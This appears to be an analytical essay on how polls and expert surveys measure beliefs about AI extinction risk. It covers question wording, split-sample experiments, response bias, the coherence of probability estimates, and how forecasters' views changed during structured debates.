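Open questions give the lowest figures for AI. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the population would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction and 37% for pandemics. The Existential Risk Observatory, a research and campaign group, asked similar open questions and found 7% in the United States and 11% in the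 Netherlands. When YouGov let British respondents pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17% chose AI.

Respondents picked only about two items from YouGov's list, which should have lowered every share. The shares for climate change and pandemics were lower than in the open question, but the share for AI was nearly twice as high. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI unprompted but find it plausible once they see it, or that they think of it but are embarrassed to write it down. Either way, the 9% figure does not measure how likely people think the outcome is. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance will leave it out if three other causes seem more likely. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible still has three boxes to fill, and may put AI in one of them.

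| What the poll asked | Result | What the result counts |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of extinction by AI before 2100 (US) | 15% | The median person's probability |
| How likely extinction by AI is (US) | 44% | People who chose "very" or "somewhat" likely |
| How worried people are about a threat to human existence (US) | 55% | People who chose "very" or "somewhat" worried |
| Whether reducing the risk should be a global priority (US) | 59% | People who agreed |
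| Which of the listed causes are most likely (Britain) | 17% | People who picked AI |
| Which causes come to mind (Britain) | 9% | People who named AI |

Only the first row contains a probability of extinction, but a headline could present any of these percentages as the public's estimate of how likely AI is to wipe us out.

### Using words well

Writers should print a numerical range next to each probability word. "Likely" means 66% to 100% for the IPCC, 66% to 90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 60% to 90% for NATO, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. Readers can't be expected to know which scale a writer is using, and an experiment by Budescu and colleagues shows that a table elsewhere in the document helps only a little. Budescu also recommends that the ranges not overlap, that their limits follow how the public uses the words, and that writers be free to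 print a narrower range when the evidence supports it.

Official scales of probability phrases are too coarse at the low end for AI risk. The lowest phrase on the IPCC's scale, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything below 1%. The superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by AI were 0.0001% by 2030 and 0.38% by 2100, so the phrase would describe both, although they differ by a factor of 3,800. Writers should give probabilities below 1% as numbers instead of phrases.

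Surveys that pair words with probability ranges should check that the words fit the ranges. At the Harvard event, the 20–40% option was labeled "possible but unlikely", and the lowest option, under 5%, was labeled "very unlikely or impossible". Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3% also considers it possible, and may choose the 20–40% option because of its label.

The outcome and the time period belong in the same sentence as the probability, because people cut quotations short. "AI could kill us all" would be more useful as "I think there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI will kill all humans before the end of 2036." The second version replaces "could" with "will", sets a fixed date, and gives both a lower and an upper bound on the probability.

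Pollsters who want to keep verbal answers for speed and comparison with older polls can ask the same respondents for a number afterwards. They could then publish the probabilities that respondents call "somewhat likely" beside the share who chose that answer.

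## Testing a wording by giving different versions to random groups

In a split-sample experiment, each respondent sees one randomly chosen version of a question, and the researchers compare the groups' answers. In a large sample of AI researchers, random assignment gives each version roughly the same mix of optimists, pessimists, people who have worried about extinction for years and people who have never thought about it. It also roughly balances traits that nobody measured. The groups then differ only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a chance difference is likely to be. If the gap between the answers is clearly larger than that, researchers can attribute it to the wording.

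Comparing two surveys from different years can't isolate the effect of wording in this way. If AI Impacts had asked only the general extinction question in 2022 and only the loss-of-control version in 2023, the mean would have risen from 15.7% to 19.4%, and a journalist could have reported that ChatGPT had made researchers more worried. But AI Impacts asked both versions in both years. The mean for the general version rose by only half a percentage point and the mean for the loss-of-control version fell by about one point. Neither change is distinguishable from chance, so nearly all of the 3.7-point rise would have come from the change of question.

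### How the researcher survey divides its respondents

AI Impacts puts most of its survey questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents, so the survey can cover far more topics than one person could get through in 15 minutes. In 2023, each person estimated dates for four of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, which gave about 250 estimates per task. About a quarter of respondents answered questions about what AI systems will be like in 2043.

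The general extinction wording went to twice as many people as either of the other two. This made its result more precise, while the standard errors of the differences were practically the same as they would have been with three equal groups.

According to AI Impacts, each of these random draws is independent of the others, with one main exception. The group that got the loss-of-control wording and the group that got the general wording therefore include about the same proportion of people who had rated everyday risks, or who had answered about tasks instead of occupations. An analyst can compare the extinction wordings without adjusting for the other draws.

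The exception is the format of the timing questions, which stays the same for each person throughout. Grace and colleagues chose this to avoid confusion, since a person who has just typed "20" to mean 20 years might type it again in a box that asks for a percentage. Some people still typed a calendar year when asked for a number of years, and the researchers converted answers such as 2033 to 10. Keeping one format may let its effect build up from question to question, so the 17-year gap for high-level machine intelligence may differ from the gap that a single question in each format would produce.

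Random assignment keeps groups comparable only if nearly everyone stays in the analysis. For the extinction questions, the researchers excluded just two answers, which were below 0 or above 100. For the timing questions, by the count in the peer-reviewed paper, Grace and colleagues excluded about 1,360 of 17,800 sets of answers because they were incomplete, contradictory or not numerical. One exclusion rule, for probabilities that add up to 100%, can apply only to the fixed-years format. If one format loses more answers than the other, the remaining groups are no longer random halves. Losing about 8% of answers in total is unlikely to explain a gap in which one date is twice as far away as the other.

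### Testing the loss-of-control wording

In 2023, the mean answer was 19.4% for the loss-of-control wording and 16.2% for the general wording, a difference of 3.2 points. The standard deviation was 26 points for the 661 answers to the loss-of-control wording and 23 points for the 1,321 answers to the general wording.

The standard error of the gap tells us how much it would typically vary if we repeated the survey with new random groups. It depends on how spread out the answers are and on how many people gave them:

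standard error = √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) = √(1.02 + 0.40) ≈ 1.2 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives a number called *z*, here about 2.7. If the wording made no difference, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 in only 5% of surveys, and researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when its *z* is beyond those limits. You can also see how unusual the gap is by imagining all 1,982 answers split at random into groups of 661 and 1,321. Fewer than one split in a hundred would produce a gap of 3.2 points or more in either direction.

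| Comparison | Gap in means | Standard error | *z* | Chance of so large a gap if wording had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control against general wording, 2023 | 3.2 points | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.7% |
| Loss of control against general wording, 2022 | 4.8 points | 2.7 | 1.75 | 8% |
| General wording against the 100-year limit, 2023 | 1.8 points | 1.1 | 1.7 | 9% |

If the true effect is 3.2 points, the 2022 round, with its much smaller groups, had only about a one in five chance of finding a significant gap. The 2022 result is therefore consistent with the 2023 one, and it points in the same direction. Combining the two rounds, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an effect of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1 and raises *z* to 3.2.

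The 2023 survey had three wordings and so three possible pairs to compare, which makes a significant gap more likely to appear by chance than with a single pair. A simple and rather strict correction multiplies the 0.7% by three, giving about 2%, so the loss-of-control effect remains significant.

The gap for the 100-year limit wasn't significant, but it may still be real. The test of mentioning biased AI systems as an example of safety research was more conclusive. Among 1,329 respondents, Grace and colleagues found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between the two versions. With a sample that large, a true difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations is unlikely, so they had good grounds for combining the versions.

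### Why the choice of statistic matters

The median doubled from 5% to 10% because 51% of the people who got the loss-of-control wording gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who got the general wording. The doubling makes the effect of the wording look much larger than the 3.2-point gap between means does. The 2022 results had the same two medians, and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that the difference might arise only because different people got the two questions and the median lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%.

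Testing these shares instead of the means changes which wording effect is significant. The *z* for loss of control falls from 2.7 to about 1.8, while the *z* for the 100-year limit, which lowered the share giving at least 10% to 41%, rises from 1.7 to about 2.5. Perhaps the loss-of-control wording mainly raised answers that were already high, while the time limit brought some people who would have said 10% down to 5% or less. A researcher who chooses the statistic after seeing the data can make either effect look established and the other doubtful. Choosing the statistic beforehand and publishing the choice prevents this. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance.

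Answers about extinction are so skewed that, with 15 people in each group, a single answer of 90% can decide the result of a test comparing the groups' means, though the test still works with hundreds of people in each group.

Even in a large sample, comparing means can hide changes among small probabilities. For example, if a new wording leads 50 people in a group of 100 to lower their answer from 1% to 0.01%, and five to raise theirs from 50% to 60%, each change shifts the mean by about half a percentage point, in opposite directions. A test of means would then show no difference, although half of the group now think the risk is a hundred times smaller.

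Two other kinds of test would detect it. A rank test, such as the Mann–Whitney test, ranks all the answers together and checks whether one group's answers tend to be higher. It uses only the order, so the highest answer has the same effect whether it is 90% or 20%. A test on a logarithmic scale compares the ratios between answers, so a fall from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as one from 10% to 1%. This makes it suitable for testing whether the answer format changes estimates by orders of magnitude.

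Many people answer 0%, and zero has no logarithm, so an analyst who uses logarithms has to replace the zeros with a small number. The choice of number affects the result. Suppose 10% of one group and 5% of the other answer 0%. Replacing the zeros with 0.0001% instead of 0.1% changes the measured ratio between the groups by a factor of 1.4. A rank test avoids this because it uses only the order of the answers, and zero is always the lowest.

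Grace and colleagues faced an even more extreme version of this problem with their dates because they recorded "never" as 100 million years. One such answer among 800 people raises the mean by 125,000 years. They therefore used Yuen's test, which compares means after removing a share of the highest and lowest answers from each group. In the group that named years for fixed probabilities, 13 of the 39 changes between 2022 and 2023 were significant, while about two would be expected by chance alone. Because these tests compared years, they can show that the answers changed, but not whether the cause was news about AI or a different set of respondents.

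### How many people a test needs

Before running an experiment, researchers can work out how many people they need. The usual standard is an 80% chance of finding a significant gap if a real effect of a given size exists. The number of people in each group is then

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / gap²

where 1.96 is the limit for significance and 0.84 gives the 80% chance. With a standard deviation of 23 points, finding a gap of two points takes about 2,070 people per group. That is more than 4,100 in total, and the 2023 survey, the largest of AI researchers at the time, had 2,778.

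The last column of the table applies if each person answers both versions and the correlation between the two answers is 0.8.

| Gap to detect | People per group, one version each | Total, one version each | Total, both versions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8,300 | 16,600 | 1,660 |
| 2 points | 2,070 | 4,140 | 415 |
| 5 points | 330 | 660 | 66 |
| 10 points | 83 | 166 | 17 |

Halving the difference a test must detect quadruples the number of people it needs, so small effects quickly become too expensive to find. At AI Impacts' rate of $50 a person, testing for a two-point difference would cost over $200,000.

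The problem is worse for small expert panels. The persuasion tournament had 32 AI experts. If the Institute had given each of two wordings to 16 of them, and their answers had the same standard deviation as the researchers', it could have reliably detected only a gap of about 23 points or more. No two wordings in the researcher survey differed by more than five points. If the answers were analyzed on a logarithmic scale and had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the same 32 people would be enough to detect a tenfold change. The panel could therefore show whether experts react as strongly to odds and examples as the college graduates did, but not whether a phrase like "human inability to control" shifts their answers slightly.

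A finding of "no significant effect of wording" in a panel of 30 experts is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter, unless the report also gives the smallest effect the panel could have detected. It is more useful to test the wording on a large group of similar people first, then give the panel the version that worked best.

### Giving each person both versions

Having each person answer both versions removes most of the noise that comes from differences between people. A pessimist who gives 60% to one version and 63% to the other contributes a difference of 3 points, even if most others gave 5%. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.8, this design needs a tenth as many people as giving each version to a separate group, as the table shows, and a panel of 32 could detect a gap of about seven points instead of 23. If the correlation is 0.5, it needs a quarter as many people.

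However, people who see both versions may notice how they are related. A respondent who has just given 5% to extinction from AI advances in general is unlikely to give 10% to extinction from a loss of control, which is only part of that risk. The effect found in the researcher survey might therefore shrink or even reverse, but that wouldn't show that it was never real. Most people who answer a survey, and most journalists who quote it, see only one version, so separate groups give the better estimate of how much a published figure depends on its wording. Giving both versions shows instead whether respondents think the difference in wording matters once they see it.

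A combined design gives everyone both versions in random order, with other questions in between. The order has to be random because otherwise the effect of the wording is mixed up with the effect of answering a second time. The first answers form an ordinary split-sample experiment, which the second question can't influence. The second answers show how far people adjust when they see the other version. Zhu and colleagues did something similar when they reversed the formats between the first and fifth of their surveys.

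### The misread response counts

The researcher survey is easy to misread because it splits its sample. In 2022, only 149 of the 738 respondents answered the general extinction question. Critics mistakenly took this to mean that the other 80% had skipped it, and that the published median reflected only the few who cared enough to answer.

Most of the other respondents never saw the general wording, because 162 got the loss-of-control wording and others went to different parts of the survey. Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw each question answered it, so at most about 165 people saw the general wording and fewer than 20 skipped it. The 149 who answered it were a random selection of the respondents, except for the effects of those skips and of people leaving the survey earlier.

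Dropout was a problem in 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents (73%) finished the survey. About 180 people didn't answer the question on long-run impact, which went to everyone and was the first to mention extinction. Only around 20 more dropped out between that question and the end. Few people can therefore have left in protest at the later question about the probability of extinction, though some may have left at the earlier one.

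In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey. A quarter answered the version with the 100-year limit, a share that again looked low to anyone who overlooked the other two versions. Altogether, 2,637 people (95%) answered one of the three versions, and 2,704 (97%) answered the question on long-run impact. AI Impacts also considers the worst case, in which the 5% who left early and the 5% who skipped the question were the least worried people. The true median would then be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

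Much of the confusion would disappear if survey reports printed beside each result how many people saw the question and how many answered it. AI Impacts has published these counts for 2023, but in a separate file that few people who read the headlines will open.

### People who never reply

Most people invited to the survey never took it, which is a more serious concern. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, when the researchers got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses. For 2024, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%, and 1,580 of those replies remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. The 2023 rate was 14% if bounced addresses are included, so the fall from 2023 to 2024 may be a little smaller than it looks.

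Random assignment makes the groups comparable, so the 3.2-point effect of the loss-of-control wording is a sound estimate for the kind of researcher who replies. But if worried researchers are more likely to reply, the answers to every wording will be too high, and random assignment doesn't correct for that.

In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If such people were more than about 1.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else, they would make up less than half of the researchers invited, and the median for the whole field would be below 5%. Response rates do differ this much between other groups. When Grace and colleagues looked up random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women only 66% as common.

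The vague invitation and several other facts suggest that opinions about extinction did not strongly influence who replied. About 3,270 people opened the survey and 492 of them left without answering anything, but those 492 could have seen at most the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median, so the shortage of industry researchers probably matters little. Researchers who studied in Asia gave a higher median than others and were somewhat less likely to reply, which would make the survey's estimate too low. These facts, together with the 5% median among people who had hardly thought about the subject, make a large bias unlikely, but a moderate one is harder to rule out.

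AI Impacts defends its 15% response rate as normal for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but around 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations, and a similar survey of AI researchers published in 2025 got 4%. That is a fair reply to the charge that the survey was badly run, but it doesn't show that the people who replied are typical.

Researchers can also use random assignment to test ways of recruiting respondents. In 2023, the researchers offered $50 to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so the researchers offered it to everyone. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50. If the higher payment brought in many more people and the answers stayed the same, those who need persuading would probably hold similar views to those who don't.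 Less formal trials in 2022 show why the assignment has to be random. Katja Grace sent out invitations with different logos and affiliations and saw no systematic difference in replies, but she was also changing other things and favouring the versions that seemed to work, and she says it wasn't a careful experiment.

With all three wordings combined, the share of respondents who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, the latest round. The samples are large enough that this rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers may have become more worried, but the same rise would have appeared with no change of opinion if the response rate of people who give high answers, relative to everyone else's, had risen by a factor of about 1.2. The overall response rate fell by about a third between the two rounds.

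## Checking one person's answers against each other

Random groups show how a wording shifts the average answer, but not whether any one respondent has a consistent view. To find that out, a survey has to ask the same person several related questions. The rules of probability limit which answers can all be right together, even when nobody knows the right answer to any of them. Five rules cover most questions about AI catastrophe:

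- Extinction by AI can't be likelier than an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, because everyone dying includes a tenth dying.
- Extinction by AI can't be likelier than extinction from any cause.
- An event can't be likelier by an earlier date than by a later one.
- A part can't be likelier than the whole. For example, extinction through loss of control of AI can't be likelier than extinction through AI in general.
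- If outcomes exclude each other and cover every possibility, their probabilities must add up to 100%.

### One respondent's answers

Suppose a respondent called Ana fills in a survey that allows all five checks.

| Rule | Ana's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction no likelier than AI catastrophe, by 2100 | 4% and 10% | Passes |
| AI extinction by 2050 no likelier than by 2100 | 1% and 4% | Passes |
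| AI extinction no likelier than extinction from any cause, by 2100 | 4% and 3% | Fails by 1 point |
| Extinction through loss of control no likelier than AI extinction, by 2100 | 5% and 4% | Fails by 1 point |
| Good, neutral and bad long-run outcomes add up to 100% | 50%, 30% and 30% | Fails by 10 points |

Percentage points are a poor measure of a violation when the probabilities are tiny. If someone gives 0.001% to extinction by AI and 0.00001% to extinction from any cause, the first answer exceeds the second by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, but it is 100 times as large. An analyst should therefore record the ratio as well.

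An analyst can measure the inconsistency in a set of answers with one number, the smallest total change that removes every contradiction. Ana gave 5% for loss of control, 4% for AI and 3% for any cause. Each category includes the one before it, so the percentages should stay level or rise. Changing the 5% and the 3% to 4% would remove the contradictions, so her total is two percentage points.

### Why medians can't replace the check

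Most reports give only group medians, which can hide contradictions. Suppose three people estimate the risk of extinction from AI and then from any cause. One answers 2% and 1%, another 5% and 4%, and the third 1% and 10%. The medians are 2% for AI and 4% for any cause, which are consistent even though two of the three people contradicted themselves. If the same people answered both questions, a higher median for AI than for any cause would prove that at least one person contradicted themselves. The loss-of-control anomaly in the researcher survey doesn't prove this, because the same people didn't answer both questions.

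Adding medians, like multiplying them, can suggest a contradiction even when everyone is consistent. Suppose three people each put the chance of extinction at 3%, but one attributes all of that risk to AI, another to nuclear war and the third to a pandemic. The median is 3% for extinction from any cause and zero for each separate cause.

Something like this seems to have happened in the persuasion tournament. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38% for AI, 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for pathogens and 0.0043% for other natural causes. These add up to 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave when the Institute asked about extinction from any cause. Some of the gap may come from causes that nobody asked about, but much of it probably comes from using medians. Among all the participants who gave a figure above zero, the median yearly risks for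 AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to about half of the median for any cause, while the means add up to about 90% of the mean for any cause. Means suit this check better because the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means.

Forecasts can also look contradictory because they concern different events. A forum post called *is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complains about inconsistent forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Its users gave human extinction a 0.5% chance, but their answers to another set of questions implied a 3.5% chance of the population falling by 95% or more. A reader replied that both forecasts can be right if about 14% of such collapses end in extinction.

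### What the tournament data would allow

Nobody appears to have published the share of experts, superforecasters or members of the public who broke these rules when forecasting AI catastrophe. The closest figure is about when advanced AI will arrive. In the 2023 researcher survey, 7% of participants gave lower probabilities for later dates.

Anyone could work out the inconsistency rates for the tournament, because the Forecasting Research Institute has published the anonymised forecasts and its code in the xpt-lib repository. The tournament asked for the probability of catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100 from AI, nuclear weapons, natural causes and all causes together, which makes 24 forecasts per person. These allow 12 comparisons of extinction with catastrophe, 16 of one date with the next and 18 of a single cause with all causes.

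The lowest nonzero forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was about 1 in 100 billion. The lowest nonzero forecast for extinction from natural causes was about 1 in 670 million, which is 150 times higher. So whoever gave the 1 in 100 billion must have put natural causes at exactly zero, skipped that question or contradicted themselves.

Some violations may not be errors of reasoning. Participants could revise their forecasts for months, so someone might have raised their figure for AI in September and forgotten to update the total they had entered in July. Comparing the dates of the forecasts, where the data include them, would help separate outdated answers from confused ones.

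The survey after the tournament allows a stricter check. The probability of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the probability that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070 multiplied by the probability of extinction by 2100 if it does. The AI experts who took part gave a median of 2% for extinction by AI, and 6% for extinction if such AI exists by 2070. If one person gave both answers, and the 6% covered only extinction by AI, the answers would be consistent only if that person put the chance of such AI by 2070 at one in three or less. But the 6% also includes extinction from other causes, so a higher chance wouldn't prove a contradiction.

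### Two answers from each AI researcher

Everyone who completed the AI Impacts survey answered the question about long-run impact, whose worst option is "extremely bad", and one of three wordings of an overlapping question about extinction or disempowerment. Grace and colleagues compare groups' answers to these questions and describe them as mostly consistent, but they don't report how often one person's two answers agreed.

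The group figures show that some people answered the two questions differently. About 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 47% for the general extinction wording and 51% for the loss-of-control wording. Because the groups were random, then apart from small chance differences between them, at least 9% of those who got the general wording and at least 13% of those who got the loss-of-control wording must have given 10% or more to extinction or disempowerment but less than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. The true shares could be much higher, because people with the opposite pattern of answers shrink the gap between the group figures.

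Giving a higher answer to the extinction question isn't always a contradiction, because only the other question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A weaker AI could help to kill everyone first, and then high-level machine intelligence would never exist. But this rarely explains a large gap. Suppose a respondent gives 5% to an extremely bad outcome and 15% to extinction or disempowerment. If she sees a 20% risk in a future without high-level machine intelligence, then

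15% = *h* × 5% + (1 − *h*) × 20%

where *h* is her probability that such machines will ever exist. This gives *h* = 1/3. She would have to think that they will probably never arrive, and that a future without them is four times as dangerous. A simpler explanation is that she considers permanent disempowerment bad but not "extremely bad", or that she didn't look back at her earlier answer.

A researcher could use the published responses to subtract one answer from the other for each of more than 2,600 people. The differences would show whether most people raised their answer a little or a few raised it a lot. The researcher could test the idea that about a quarter of respondents split their probability evenly, since those people should have typed 20% for one question and 50% for the other. They could also check whether people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give more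 consistent answers to the two questions.

### The safety researchers' survey of 2021

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two overlapping questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They estimated the probability that the value of the future will be "drastically less than it could have been", once because of too little technical AI safety research and once because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for unintended behaviour, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

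Bensinger's notes explained why the answers might differ. The research question compared our future with one in which humanity makes a huge effort, such as 10,000 top researchers working for the equivalent of 200 years before advanced AI arrives. Someone who thinks AI might go wrong even after such an effort should give a lower answer to the research question.

Bensinger published comments from 19 respondents beside their answers. Twelve gave the research question the lower probability, two gave both questions the same probability, and five gave the research question the higher one. A checker who assumed that too little research could do harm only through AI misbehaving would count those five as inconsistent, but three of them gave reasons that make the order sensible. One, who answered 10% to the research question and 5% to the other, thought that such a large research effort might also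 fix failures of coordination between people. Another, who answered 73% and 70%, was thinking of dangers from AI that have technical solutions but don't involve AI disobeying its makers. The third, who answered 98% and 96%, saw a remote chance that people would deliberately save a small part of the future's value. The other two pointed to ambiguities in the wording.

The comments also show how much one person's answer can depend on how they read the question. One respondent gave 50% for unintended behaviour but thought a narrower reading would lower it to about 15%. Another gave 56% but would have given 38% on a literal reading, because the people deploying AI may want something bad, in which case it might be good for the AI to do something else. A third wasn't sure whether "drastically less" meant a great future that could have been much better or the destruction of the world, and tried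 to answer somewhere in between.

Another survey that year asked 75 people in the same field about existential catastrophe from AI in general, including misuse. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%, well below Bensinger's figures for unintended behaviour alone. But the surveys reached different people. Among respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at his own institute, compared with 1 of 43 in the other survey. The median answer for unintended behaviour among respondents from his institute was 70%.

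### What a contradiction means

A contradiction may come from carelessness, from reading the questions differently, or from having no settled belief. The quickest way to find out which is to show the respondent both answers and ask about them. A careless person will correct one at once, and someone who read the questions differently can explain how, as Bensinger's respondents did. A person with no settled belief is likely to change whichever number seems easier to change, and may change the other on another day. Even specialists can lack a settled belief, since many of Bensinger's respondents, all of whom worked on AI risk, said their probabilities were uncertain or unstable.

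Passing every check is still weak evidence of a settled belief. Someone who enters 5% in every box breaks none of the rules about order, even though they are claiming that AI is as likely to cause extinction by 2030 as by 2100. The college graduates' medians for AI and for any cause also pass, whether given as percentages or as odds, although the two medians for AI differ by a factor of 600,000.

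### Coherence and accuracy

One reason to prefer coherent forecasts is that they can score better. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that gets a better Brier score whatever happens. The Brier score, which forecasters often use, is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Ana's 5%, 4% and 3% are incoherent, so some coherent set would score better than hers.

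| What happens by 2100 | Ana's score | Score with 4% for all three |
|---|---|---|
| No extinction | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| Extinction, but not by AI | 0.9450 | 0.9248 |
| Extinction by AI, but not through loss of control | 1.8650 | 1.8448 |
| Extinction through loss of control of AI | 2.7650 | 2.7648 |

The gain is certain but small, and 4% could still be a thousand times too high.

Studies of forecasts that researchers could check suggest that people who give coherent answers are also somewhat more accurate. In *How Generalizable Is Good Judgment?* (2017), Mellers, Baker and colleagues found that superforecasters did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates on laboratory tests of coherence. In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues combined nearly half a million estimates about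 the 2008 US presidential election from about 16,000 people, and found that giving more weight to the more coherent people improved the combined forecasts. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) reports that a similar method improved on a simple average by up to 30%.

None of these studies dealt with anything like extinction. Coherence probably predicts accuracy partly because careful people with a feel for probability tend to be both coherent and accurate, but those traits may improve accuracy less when evidence is scarce. Weighting AI researchers' survey answers by coherence would be a reasonable experiment, but the result shouldn't replace the ordinary median.

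There is less evidence that people improve when they see their own contradictions, because most of these studies corrected the answers by calculation without returning them to the respondents. An older experiment suggests that an explanation alone may not be enough. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a politically active woman called Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. The researchers then showed 58 students an argument for each answer, and 65% found the argument for the wrong answer more convincing.

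A survey on AI risk could test whether pointing out an inconsistency changes people's answers by showing a random half of the inconsistent respondents a message such as "You gave 5% to extinction by AI and 3% to extinction from any cause. Would you like to change either?" The researchers should record which number people change, because the headline estimate for AI falls if most lower the AI figure but stays the same if most raise the total. Either change would make the answers consistent, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it made them more accurate.

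## Asking the same people again, with and without discussion

Someone can give answers that are consistent with one another in March, then give quite different but equally consistent answers in June. To find out how firmly people hold their estimates, researchers have to ask them the same question at least twice.

Two rounds of an ordinary survey can't show whether individuals changed their views, because different people may reply each time. Even when the same people reply, the median can stay the same while everyone's answer changes. Suppose three people answer 1%, 5% and 20% in March, then 20%, 1% and 5% respectively in June. The median is 5% both times.

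A person's second answer may differ from the first because of news, persuasion, or never having had an exact number in mind. Carlsmith, for example, wrote that his estimate moved between 1% and 10% partly with his mood. If researchers ask again only after a debate, they may mistake this kind of drift for the effect of the arguments. A comparison group that answers twice with no debate in between would show how much answers change without one. The best-known studies that asked people about AI risk before and after a discussion had no such group.

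### Four months of debate in the tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its 2022 persuasion tournament so that participants could change each other's minds. The two groups did not have to engage with each other's arguments until the third of four stages, when the 169 participants joined mixed teams. Teams also wrote summaries of their main arguments.

The Institute rewarded participants for good explanations and for correctly predicting the answers of the experts and the superforecasters. Participants could therefore do well by learning how the other group thought, but they gained nothing by moving their own answers closer to that group's.

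Even so, Karger and colleagues report in *Forecasting existential risks* (2023) that four months of discussion moved neither camp much. They say the tournament's most puzzling scientific question is why rational forecasters with incentives to persuade each other did not converge after exchanging "millions of words and thousands of forecasts".

The participants who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar reports that the top fifth of experts on this measure, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by AI. That is much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to the 3% given by the AI experts as a whole. Perhaps these five came to understand the sceptics and moved towards their view, or perhaps they were sceptical from the start and so found other sceptics easy to predict.

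The Institute did ask some questions in the same form before and after the tournament, though not about probabilities. It asked participants how they would divide an imaginary $50 billion among several global risks if nobody were yet spending anything on them. The superforecasters gave the largest share to AI at the start. At the end, they gave the largest share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI. Some of this small shift may come from people who didn't answer the second survey.

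Rosenberg and colleagues quote several readers who thought the participants hadn't engaged with the subject properly. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little. One participant said that his team became less active as the tournament went on. Another saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why he took AI more seriously than others did.

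### Eight weeks of argument

The Institute's 2023 study of sceptics and worried participants was partly a test of these complaints. The sceptics had all given extinction by AI a probability below 1% in the tournament and written good explanations. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists. The Institute expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%, and others had recommended them as able to present that view clearly.

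The sceptics began by reading essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Everyone debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views. They then looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

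| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Worried group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Worried group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Ten of the eleven sceptics changed their estimates. Five raised them, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell and their median barely rose, so the median alone would suggest that their opinions were fixed.

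In the worried group, six people lowered their estimates, five kept them and nobody raised theirs. If each of the six had been as likely to go up as down, they would all have moved the same way only about 3% of the time, so this was probably more than random drift. But the discussion doesn't seem to have been the main cause. Three of the six, including one who went from 60% to 30%, said it was because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that falls short of it, and the sixth gave no reason.

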